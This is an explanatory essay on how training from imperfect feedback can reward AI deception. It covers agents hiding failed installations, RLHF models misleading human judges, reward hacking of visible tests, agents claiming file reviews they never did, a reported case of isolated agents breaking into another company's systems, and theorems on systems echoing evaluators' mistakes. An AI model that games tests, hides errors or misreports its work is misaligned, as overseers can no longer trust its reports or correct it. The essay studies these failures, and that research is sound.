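Decoupled approval depends on accurate approval, and in these experiments the scores came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carries out. The proof also excludes self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves. A coding agent that edits the file where its reward is stored might raise every score equally, in which case decoupling could remove the incentive to edit it. A hidden security flaw is more like a self-aggrandizing action,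 because it raises the engineer's opinion of the code that contains it.

### Pay that depends only on what the employer observes

Economists faced the same restriction decades earlier. An employer, the *principal*, wants a worker, the *agent*, to put in effort but can't observe it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016), which awarded Bengt Holmström a share of that year's economics prize, gives the example of a company's owner and its chief executive.

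In the model of Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, the outcome x depends on both effort a and luck. The principal can promise pay s(x) but can't promise pay that depends on a. The agent values pay and dislikes effort, which plays the same part as the computing charge in the two-state example. Suppose now that the principal can also observe a second signal y, such as a report from a supervisor. Holmström derived a necessary and sufficient condition for pay s(x, y) to improve on s(x). The signal helps unless the probability of x and y given effort factors as

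f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) h(x, a),

which means that, once x is known, y says nothing more about effort. This is the *informativeness principle*.

A designer can test a new measurement for a feedback rule by asking whether it adds information about the latent variable beyond what the rule's existing measurements provide. A second display wired to the same thermometer fails this test. A measurement can pass even if the agent has no effect on it. As VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains, when oil prices rise, nearly every oil company makes large profits whether or not its chief executive is any good. The profits of other oil firms therefore help an owner interpret their own firm's profits. Similarly, if deliberately broken programs also pass a software test, the evaluator should give less weight to a pass.

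A measurement that passes the test may still not belong in the rule. In the setting of Dye and Sridharan's *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design* (2005), whether to include it also depends on how severe the conflict between principal and agent is.

The reason for the principle also changes in AI training. In Holmström's model, a better signal is valuable because it reduces the luck in a worker's pay, and a worker who dislikes risk demands compensation for luck. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring a worker's actions brings no gain if the worker is indifferent to risk, and a system trained to maximise average reward is usually closer to being indifferent. An employer can let a risk-neutral worker keep all the returns in exchange for a fixed fee, but this works only because somebody can observe the returns. In Holmström's model the effort is hidden and the payoff is visible, whereas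 a developer who can't tell whether code is secure doesn't observe the payoff. Extra measurements are useful in training mainly because they help separate good outcomes from bad ones that otherwise look the same.

### Incomplete contracts and unmeasured work

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts can't do this, partly because some facts are *non-contractible*. Either nobody can observe them, or the parties can observe them but can't prove them to a court. The second case resembles training in which an engineer can see that code is clumsy but the grading program accepts only test results. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

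Gaps in measurement become harmful when an agent has several tasks, a problem known as *multitasking*. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount an example from Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. A fixed salary may therefore be better, even though the scores are informative and cost little to collect. This qualifies the informativeness principle, because a measurement can be good evidence about one kind of work and still do harm when the rule uses it, by drawing effort away from work that nobody measures.

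Wang and Huang apply this model to AI systems. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities of its output, and the evaluator covers only K of them. Quality i has true importance wᵢ and, if the evaluator covers it, reward weight rᵢ. Let λ be the share of the agent's behaviour that follows the evaluation rather than the principal's goals. The agent behaves as if a covered quality had weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an uncovered one (1 − λ)wᵢ. Wang and Huang prove that an uncovered quality never gets more than the ideal effort, and that it always gets less when production is the same for every quality and none drops to zero.

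An agent divides its effort between two equally important qualities, passing tests and ease of maintenance. Each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluator covers only the tests. With w = r = 1, the ideal split is half and half. At λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5, and the agent spends 80% of its effort on the tests. At λ = 0.9, it spends 99%.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that their model leaves out helpful cases in which effort on a covered quality may also improve an uncovered one, as when clearer code passes more tests and is easier to maintain. One of their corollaries, that a covered quality gets more than the ideal effort whenever its reward weight exceeds its true importance, is too strong, because a second quality with a far larger reward weight can draw effort away from the first. The general result depends on λ, which somebody has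 to estimate by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation.

Human contracts have gaps, but they work because other institutions fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine hiring a person to carry boxes across a room under a contract that mentions only boxes. If a vase appears in the way, the person walks around it, because courts, reputation and ordinary decency in effect add a rule against breaking things. A robot rewarded per box has no such rule. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems to draw on norms outside their reward functions. But even if a system knows the norm about vases, an evaluator can't enforce it through feedback without learning whether the vase broke.

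*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of input and output. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the 2018 paper as mostly a conceptual framework and formulates the choice of reward as an optimisation problem.

### Where the analogy fails

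A contract takes the agent's aims as given. In Holmström's model, the worker wants money and dislikes effort, and pay changes the worker's choices but not those preferences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system's goal conflicts with people's whenever the stated reward differs from what people actually value, so the system can need incentives even though its designers seem to set its goal themselves.

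That reply assumes the system pursues its stated reward. But training only makes behaviour that scored well more likely, and the system may come to pursue something that was only correlated with high scores. When the repair and the fake earn the same reward, a developer can't rely on the assumption, often made by economists, that an indifferent agent takes the action the principal prefers, because training may give the system a habit of doing either. The habit can also persist after feedback stops, whereas a worker has no reason to chase a bonus the firm has abolished.

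*Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that AI agents arguably lack the self-interest that incentive schemes rely on, and that the problem with them is often competence. The restriction on feedback applies to honest mistakes too. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that an agent with the same incentives as its principal can still do what the principal doesn't want if the two have different information. A coding agent trying to write secure code may unknowingly leave in a flaw, and an engineer who hasn't found the flaw will reward the agent for the code.

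## Checking what the rule rewards when the system acts

A coding agent's actions affect what appears in the log the engineer reads. When a system can influence what the evaluator sees, the designer has to work through the system's options to find out what the rule rewards. For each option, the designer asks what would happen, what the evaluator would see, and what the evaluator would conclude.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) does this mathematically for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers use to finetune many chatbots. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a learning algorithm then trains the system to score well with that model. Earlier theory assumed that the people see everything that happens. Lang and colleagues drop only this assumption.

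### What comparisons teach the system

A *history*, s, is the sequence of states the world passes through during one attempt at a task. Its *return*, G(s), is the total true reward over that sequence. The system sees the states, but the evaluator sees only O(s), where O is the *observation function*. For a software agent, s might include every file on the computer, while O(s) is only the log.

Several histories can produce the same log, so the evaluator has to guess which one happened. The evaluator's *belief* B(s′ | o) is the probability they give to history s′ after observing o. They value a log at the average return of the histories that could have produced it, weighted by this belief. They usually choose the higher-valued of two logs, and do so more reliably when the difference in value is large. Lang and colleagues consider this an optimistic model of real people.

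The standard algorithm treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen the histories themselves. With unlimited comparisons and no randomness in the observations, it learns the return

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over all histories s′,

up to an added constant, which makes no difference to which policy is best.

Let P^π(s) be the probability of history s under policy π. People want a policy that maximises J(π) = Σ P^π(s) G(s), but training maximises J_obs(π) = Σ P^π(s) G_obs(s). Changing the order of summation gives J_obs(π) = Σ B^π(s) G(s), where B^π(s) is the average probability that evaluators assign to s when the system follows π. J depends on how often good histories happen, while J_obs depends on how strongly evaluators believe that they happened. This also applies to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward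 model.

J_obs would equal J if the evaluator knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, because they could then calculate how well the policy does on average without observing anything. Real evaluators don't know the policy, and training keeps changing it.

Evaluators can't always avoid the problem by answering the comparisons differently. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between actions a, b and c, and no pattern of answers makes it pick c, the best choice. Action c occasionally leads to the result of a, but its usual result looks identical to b's, so those two results get the same learned reward. If that reward is higher than the reward for a's result, the agent picks b, because b always produces the higher-reward observation. If it is lower, the agent picks a.

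### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a history. The *overestimation error* E⁺(s) is the amount by which G_obs(s) exceeds G(s), and the *underestimation error* E⁻(s) is the amount by which G_obs(s) is below G(s). Each error is zero otherwise. Averaging them over the histories that a policy produces gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π).

Lang and colleagues then define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy. The policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's, and *overjustification* if its E⁻ and J are both lower. The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require any intention to deceive.

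Correcting an evaluator's underestimate is normally good, but it becomes a fault, called overjustification, when the true return also falls. The paper's example is a PhD student who meets their advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to discuss next steps, but spends the whole hour on last week's work. The advisor learns more about that work, but they have no time left to plan.

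The paper's main theorem (Theorem 4.5) assumes deterministic observations, meaning that each state always produces the same observation, though several states may share one. Let π* be a truly optimal policy that doesn't maximise J_obs, and let π_obs be a policy that maximises J_obs but isn't truly optimal. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. For any history, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's histories gives

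E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side increases. The left-hand side must increase too, so E⁺ rises, E⁻ falls, or both. If E⁺ rises, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also risen. If E⁻ falls, the policy shows overjustification, because J has also fallen.

The theorem assumes deterministic observations because its proof uses them to show that the standard algorithm learns G_obs. The condition on the two policies excludes cases in which training happens to produce a truly optimal policy.

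Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They call J_obs − J a policy's *evaluation error*. A worse policy can look optimal only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference between their true returns.

A trained system can also be better than it looks, as another example in Lang and colleagues shows, adapted here to code. Suppose an agent can repair a bug at its source, but the reviewer can't tell this repair from a change that destroys customer data. The agent can also write a decent workaround, which the reviewer can't tell from a slightly worse one. Training favours the workaround because the worst change it could be, as far as the reviewer can tell, is much less harmful. The workaround is better than the reviewer thinks, but worse than the repair.

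### Hiding a failed installation

The paper's main worked example is an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads the log. The agent has already installed the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point. It can now stop, or it can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. If it tries, it can let any errors appear in the log or suppress them. Success appears in the log either way and is worth another 10 points. A failure loses 5 points if the errors are visible and 5 + r if they are hidden, where r is how much the user minds the concealment.

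If the log confirms the drivers and then shows nothing more, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose r is 1, the installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks these two explanations are equally likely. The evaluator then values the log at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. A visible failure gets −4, so the agent loses less when it hides a failure.

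| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average return | Average return as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the agent that suppresses errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5 points.

Let p_H be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure on seeing the silent log. The two ways of installing differ only when the installation fails, and then hiding the error pays if

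p_H < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is about 83%, so the evaluator has to be very suspicious before openness scores higher than silence. With r = 5 it drops to 50%, because an evaluator who minds concealment more also marks the silent log down more.

But making evaluators more suspicious isn't a general remedy. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten and p_H is 90%. The agent should now stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, but the evaluator values the resulting log at −4.4 because it looks like a hidden failure. An open attempt has an average return of −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly on average. Training therefore selects an agent that shows overjustification, meaning that it still attempts an installation that will probably fail because doing so openly shows the evaluator that it isn't hiding a failure.

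Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below a third, stopping is the best policy, but training does not select it at any level of suspicion. This is because an agent that stops leaves the silent log every time, while an agent that hides its failures leaves it only when it fails and otherwise shows the evaluator a success.

### Paying to be seen

In the second worked example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can choose whether to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The normal log shows only errors. The agent can request a verbose log that confirms success, but the evaluator would rather not read it. Success earns 5 points, or 4 with the verbose log, and failure loses 1 point. The installation succeeds half the time. If the normal log shows nothing, either NumPy is installed or the agent skipped it.

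| What the agent does after installing Python | True value | Value to an evaluator who thinks NumPy is there with probability 10% | The same at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with the normal log | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

An evaluator whose trust is below 30% gets an agent that floods the log to prove that it did the work, while a more trusting evaluator gets an agent that skips the work. Normal installation never scores highest at any level of trust, because skipping produces the same silent log with no risk of a visible error. The obvious fix is to change the log rather than the evaluator. Adding one short line to confirm success would distinguish between the two explanations for a silent log with almost no effort.

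Lang and colleagues checked their thresholds by training reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator and computing the best policy for each model. They varied the evaluator's belief and the size of the penalty. The agent's behaviour changed where predicted in the CUDA example, and differed from the predictions in only four cases in the NumPy example.

### When the algorithm knows what the evaluator believes

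Part of the problem is that the standard algorithm wrongly assumes the evaluator sees everything. But even given the evaluator's exact belief B and unlimited comparisons, it could learn about the return function G only through B·G, the values the evaluator assigns to observations. Two return functions with the same B·G lead the evaluator to make the same choices, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

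The ambiguity theorem describes exactly what remains uncertain. A return function fits all the comparisons if and only if it has the form

G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. Some reward on individual states must be able to produce G′, and G′ must average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation. The *ambiguity* is the set of all such G′. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant and therefore determine which policies are best.

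In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons determine only the average reward across the two cases. The true reward is 10 in both. If the evaluator thinks the cases equally likely, a reward of 30 for success with errors suppressed and −10 for success without suppression fits every comparison just as well, and an agent trained on that reward would suppress errors.

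In the NumPy example, the ambiguity contains only zero. Only one log has two possible explanations, that the system skipped NumPy or that it installed NumPy quietly. Each of the other logs has a single explanation, and because histories share states, those logs determine the return for skipping. The average for the log with two explanations then determines the return for the quiet installation.

As a proof of concept, Lang and colleagues built the evaluator's belief into the learning algorithm and compared the result with standard training in four settings, two for each example. Standard training picked a suboptimal policy in all four, while training that accounted for the belief found the optimal policy in three. In the NumPy example, the modified training chose the quiet installation with both the distrustful and the trusting evaluator. In the CUDA example, it correctly stopped when the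 installation rarely worked.

It failed in the other CUDA setting, where the installation works half the time, and kept suppressing errors because of the remaining ambiguity. The CUDA setting where it succeeded had the same ambiguity, and the paper attributes that success to luck. So the theory would lead a designer to expect only the two NumPy results again.

Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly, but if the ambiguity contains only zero, a sufficiently small error in the assumed belief produces only a small error in the inferred return. This guarantee weakens as the situation gets closer to being ambiguous. If the ambiguity contains more than zero, taking the belief into account can produce a worse policy than standard training does, because some return functions that fit all the comparisons lead to worse policies.

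The larger difficulty is obtaining B at all. Beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody has a belief about the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the features they care about. Li and colleagues object that such methods require someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks.

### Human evaluators who approved wrong answers

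OpenAI researchers described the best-known early case in 2017. They wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people judged its movements from a single camera angle. When the hand moved between the ball and the camera, it looked as if it had grasped the ball, so the people rewarded it. Lang and colleagues cite the case as an early instance of the problem they study.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most careful older experiment on language models, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They could check correctness independently, using answers from readers with no time limit for the first task and test suites averaging 34 tests per problem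 for the second.

The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One imitated people's verdicts on this kind of answer, and the other came from general preferences between chatbots. No large set of human verdicts existed for the programs. Evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in its suite. This crude reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

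They then recruited 35 people to judge answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who knew Python to judge programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges were not told whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Share of wrong verdicts, before → after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
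| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. If an evaluator scores each output 1 or 0, the average overestimation error is how often the evaluator approves a wrong output. These results therefore look like deceptive inflation relative to the model before training.

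The trained models had learned to make their mistakes harder to find. They invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were more convoluted, so evaluators relied on running tests instead. The programs passed tests that the evaluators wrote themselves and the model had never seen. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

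Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models got better at the tasks, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the gap between the reward and correctness caused the misleading, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The programming result comes from ten evaluators and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It also goes beyond the theorem, because Lang and colleagues' model covers only missing information, while these evaluators had the complete program and could have found the bug with enough time. The bug was still latent for someone with ten minutes, like the security flaw that a specialist needs days to find.

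### Agents rewarded by visible checks

Agents that write software now get much of their reward from automatic tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test error. A false positive, where a faulty solution passes, inflates the reward and reinforces the fault. A false negative, where a correct solution fails, penalises good work. *Reward hacking*, in which the agent earns the reward without solving the task, is a special case of a false positive.

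One direct way to study this is to train a model on tests it can exploit. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on coding tasks with exploitable rewards. The researchers then measured its behaviour on other tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An agent can pass those tests only by cheating, so any pass is evidence of hacking. Some versions of the model first went through *character training*, which aims to give a model lasting rules or values, but that training didn't prevent the hacking.

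With ordinary tasks, cheating is harder to distinguish from lack of skill. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows up to three tests for each problem and hides the rest. It counts a solution as a hack only if the solution passes the visible tests and a monitor finds either values copied from them or fixed answers in place of a real calculation. Failing the hidden tests isn't enough to count as a hack, since an honest programmer can also miss a case.

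This caution applies to *SpecBench* (2026), which measures reward hacking by the gap between visible and held-out pass rates. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests exercise each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine the same features as a real user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap persisted and was larger for smaller models. Some of that gap may be hacking, but smaller models are also worse at making features work together. Either way, the designer's reward is wrong, though the remedies may differ.

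*BAITBENCH* (2026) comes closer to testing what an agent chooses, because its machine-learning tasks contain optional shortcuts that raise the visible score. Two AI judges read 1,258 runs and agreed on 93.6% of them. Both labelled 681 runs, or 54%, as reward hacking. In 409 of these, at least one judge thought the exploit was directly visible in the agent's submission. In the other 272, neither did, so an evaluator who looked only at the submission might well have missed the exploit. The 54% rate is weak evidence of how often agents hack rewards in ordinary work, because the researchers planted the shortcuts.

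Agents can also go well beyond the task to reach what scores them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to run in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites the break-in as an extreme example of agents pursuing apparent success.

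Li and colleagues tested a way to remove the incentive for such behaviour. The original reward still depends only on the outcome, but a second model, the monitor, reads everything the agent did and reports any deception it finds. A third model, the verifier, checks the report, and the agent receives a penalty if the verifier confirms it. The inequality above implies that, for this to work, the expected penalty for a deceptive policy must exceed the extra evaluation error that the policy gains. The verifier can make mistakes, as long as they are too small to make a false report score better than a true one.

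The study trained three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on role-playing, web search and online shopping. Its method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in the role-playing task. On success without deception, it beat the alternatives by 15.3% in search and 39.8% in shopping. The gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent. But the monitor could read the agent's entire record, and it can't report a fact if the record contains no evidence of it.

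A system can also shape what the evaluator sees by telling them what happened, a possibility Lang and colleagues leave out. They give the example of an AI that manages someone's savings and tells them the savings are growing when they aren't. Smyth and colleagues measured something similar in current coding agents. They asked 12 models to review collections of files and report how they had done it, then compared each report with a record of which files the agent had opened. Reading a single line of a file counted as opening it.

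In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent hadn't opened every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading. About two thirds of the misleading reports claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the unopened files. The study didn't train any models, so it can't show that feedback based on final reports caused this behaviour, although such feedback would reward it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

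## Checking what the rule rewards when the system answers questions

A model that only labels code as "sound" or "flawed" has no log to edit or camera to block. It may still be hard to make honest, because developers have to rely on a judge to decide when its answers are right, and the judge may be wrong about a subtle bug. Friedl and colleagues prove several theorems about when this kind of reward produces an honest system and when it produces one that repeats the judge's mistakes.

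### Truthful answers and honest answers

An answer is *truthful* if it matches the facts, and *honest* if it matches what the answerer considers most likely. The paper's example is a football referee who decides whether a player was offside by relying on linesmen whose reports are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee follows them, the call is honest but false, and nobody with the same information could have done better.

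Now suppose another referee suspects the linesmen of taking bribes and reporting whatever suits one team, though their reports are always right. They report that a goal was onside, but the referee doesn't trust them and rules it offside. This call is also honest but false. This time the referee had all the information needed and went wrong because of a mistaken belief about the linesmen.

Friedl and colleagues express this with two causal influence diagrams. M* describes how the world works, and Mᴬ describes how the system represents it. In M*, an arrow runs from the player's position to the linesmen's report. The suspicious referee's Mᴬ has no such arrow. Let pa be the values the system observes when it answers. An answer y to a question about Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if

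P_A(Y = y | pa) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | pa) for every other value y′,

where P_A is the probability according to Mᴬ. A truthful system gives only truthful answers, whatever the distribution, and an honest system gives only honest ones.

Any system can be honest in this sense, because it always has a best guess, but being truthful may require information it doesn't have. The definition ignores confidence, so a system may answer "flawed" without qualification whether it assigns a 51% or a 99% probability to a flaw. Honesty would need a different definition if the question asked for a probability or an expected value instead of a best guess.

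The definition also assumes that the system has beliefs to report. *Two challenges for ELK* discusses how hard it is to distinguish a model's beliefs from its other representations. For example, a code model might contain one feature that tracks whether a program has a bug and another that tracks whether an engineer would notice it. An honest system answers using the first feature. To check this, a developer would have to find out what each feature represents.

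### When the truth and the best guess coincide

Developers can't reward honesty directly because they don't observe Mᴬ. But they can reward true answers when they know the facts. Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which the truthful policies are exactly the honest ones.

One condition concerns the system's ability. A system is *robustly capable* if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under every distribution shift. For example, a robustly capable weather reporter stops relying on its anemometer once it learns that it has jammed, if the reward depends on the real wind. No real system is perfect, so the theorem requires only small regret, meaning that the system's expected reward is close to the best possible under every shift.

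The other condition is that the system must be "in a position to correctly guess" Y, which means that its observations always single out one most likely value and that this value is almost certainly true. This is more demanding than the word "guess" suggests. Friedl and colleagues prove that the condition holds only if the observations determine Y with probability 1, so the referee with 99% accurate linesmen doesn't meet it.

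The proof builds on a theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024). In almost all environments, a system with regret of at most δ under a wide range of shifts must have a model whose probabilities are off by at most an amount proportional to δ. Roughly, a system can only keep adapting to changes if it represents what depends on what. The probability of Y is a sum of products of the model's probabilities, so the errors accumulate, but the total error is still at most proportional to δ. The same is true for the probability of Y given the observations.

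Suppose this last error is at most 20δ. The observations determine Y, so the true probability of the right value is 1, and the system gives that value a probability of at least 1 − 20δ. If the regret δ is below 0.025, this probability is more than one half, so the system's best guess is right and an honest answer is true. The factor of 20 is only for illustration. The actual factor grows with the number of variables that influence Y and the number of values they can take, so in a complicated environment the required level of ability could be very high.

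Rewarding the truth encourages honesty even when these conditions fail. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call after the match, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. The referee who trusts the 99% accurate linesmen does best by following them, because the call most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. That call is also the honest one, even though it is sometimes false. A system whose answers experts check against known facts is in much the same position, but problems start when the review can be wrong.

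### When the system can learn the evaluator's mistakes

Friedl and colleagues add a node E for the answer that the evaluator considers correct. The reward is 1 if the system's answer D equals E, and 0 otherwise. A system therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer that the evaluator is most likely to consider correct. Friedl and colleagues call a system with this policy an *evaluation simulator*. Christiano and colleagues called it a human simulator, but the evaluator could also be a program or another model.

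An evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, given what the system observes, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely fact. In symbols, there is a question about some variable Y and a training distribution for which

argmax P(E = y | pa) ≠ argmax P(Y = y | pa).

Under Theorem 5.1, if such mistakes occur in training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest.

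Suppose the system examines a piece of code and estimates a 90% chance that it contains a flaw. Reviewers usually overlook this kind of flaw, so they say "flawed" only 20% of the time. The honest answer, "flawed", has an expected reward of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the dishonest answer, "sound".

Now suppose the reviewer notices every kind of flaw equally well but enters the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time. The reviewer says "flawed" if the code is flawed and the entry is correct, or if the code is sound and the entry is wrong. The probability of a "flawed" verdict is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so honesty has the higher reward.

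| Reviewer | Expected reward for "flawed" (honest) | Expected reward for "sound" (dishonest) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Wrong at random 20% of the time | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Usually overlooks this kind of flaw | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't show which case applies. Suppose code like this makes up 5% of the total, and the reviewer who overlooks the flaw never raises a false alarm and judges all other code perfectly. That reviewer is wrong on 70% of this code, or 3.5% of all code. The random reviewer is wrong nearly six times as often but still rewards honesty everywhere. To reward honesty on the difficult 5%, the reviewer who never raises false alarms would have to catch at least 56% of the flaws, since 0.9 × 0.56 is just over one half.

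Random errors are harmless here only because they are equally likely in both directions. Suppose a reviewer approves half of all submissions without reading them and judges the rest perfectly. If code has a 90% chance of a flaw, the reviewer calls it "flawed" only 45% of the time, so the system is rewarded more often for answering "sound". The system can learn this mistake without predicting which submissions the reviewer will skip, because it only has to learn that approval is the more likely verdict.

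Evaluators can also make learnable mistakes even when their reasoning is perfect. The weather evaluator made the best use of the report and was still wrong on 14 days out of 100. If the system has only the same report, it can't tell which days those are. Its best guess always matches the evaluator's, so it earns the most reward by answering honestly. If the system also has a satellite picture that the evaluator lacks, the evaluator is as accurate as before, but the system can identify the 14 days. It then earns more reward on those days by giving the answer it knows to be false.

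Asking for probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Forecasters use *proper scoring rules*, which give the best average score to someone who reports their actual probabilities. As Friedl and colleagues point out, these rules take the true outcome as an input. If developers use the reviewer's verdict instead, the system scores best on average by reporting the probability of that verdict. For the overlooked flaw, it would report 20%, although it believes a flaw is 90% likely. For the random reviewer, it would report 74%, and developers who know the error rate can recover the system's belief: (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.9. To make a similar correction for the overlooked flaw, they would have to know how often reviewers miss it.

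Theorem 5.1 holds for optimal systems, and a trained system may not be optimal. In the example with 5% difficult code, a system that is honest everywhere loses 0.6 on each difficult piece, or 0.03 per piece on average. Training might miss such a small improvement, although more training makes this less likely.

The theorem also requires the system to have more accurate beliefs about the code than the reviewers do. A system that had learned the reviewers' blind spot would believe the code was sound when it said so, making it mistaken but honest. The proof excludes this case by citing the result that capable systems have accurate models, but that result holds only for systems that behave near-optimally under a wide range of shifts. A system that is optimal only on its training data may have learned to predict verdicts without forming accurate beliefs about the code.

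The formal version of the theorem also assumes that the answer doesn't affect anything else that influences the reward. This holds for a dataset that engineers labelled before the system saw it, but not for an evaluator who reads the system's answer and supporting argument before reaching a verdict, as in the experiments of Wen and colleagues. In that case the system can change the verdict as well as predict it. Dropping the assumption therefore makes the proof harder without increasing the reward for honesty. Friedl and colleagues cite Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), who partially extend the underlying result to cases where the assumption fails.

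### When the feedback is perfect

Developers might remove the mistakes by keeping only code that an engineer can judge with confidence and having a colleague check each label. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, and training a second model to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong. Suppose these measures work and every label in the training data is correct.

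Honest answers now earn full reward, but so do the answers of an evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with the code-labelling system. If the engineer labels 10,000 pieces of code correctly, a system that reports whether code is correct scores 10,000, and so does one that reports what the engineer would say. Their scores would still be equal after another 10,000 pieces of the same kind. After training, the system is given code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to detect. The honest system labels this code "flawed", while the simulator labels it "sound", as the engineer would, even when its own model makes a flaw very likely.

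Theorem 5.2 generalises the example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but some on another distribution. If the training strategy is indifferent between all systems that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

The proof first compares two goals that a system might have:

- U = 1 if D is the most likely value of Y given what the system observes, and 0 otherwise.
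- Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

During training, the most likely verdict always matches the most likely fact, so the same policies are optimal for both Ũ and U. The paper calls this *goal-environment ambiguity*. It defines Ũ as *substantially diverging* from U if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ performs very poorly on U. A distribution of code with flaws that the engineer can't detect meets this condition, because the two goals then require different answers.

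Lemma 1 completes the argument, and it applies whether or not the system answers questions. If training may output any robustly capable system, and the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal U and a substantially divergent goal Ũ, then training may output a system that pursues Ũ in new situations. The proof uses a system that is as good as possible at achieving Ũ under every distribution. In training, its policies are also optimal for U, so it counts as robustly capable and training may output it. Outside training, it reaches a distribution where the goals diverge and does very badly by the standard of U. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

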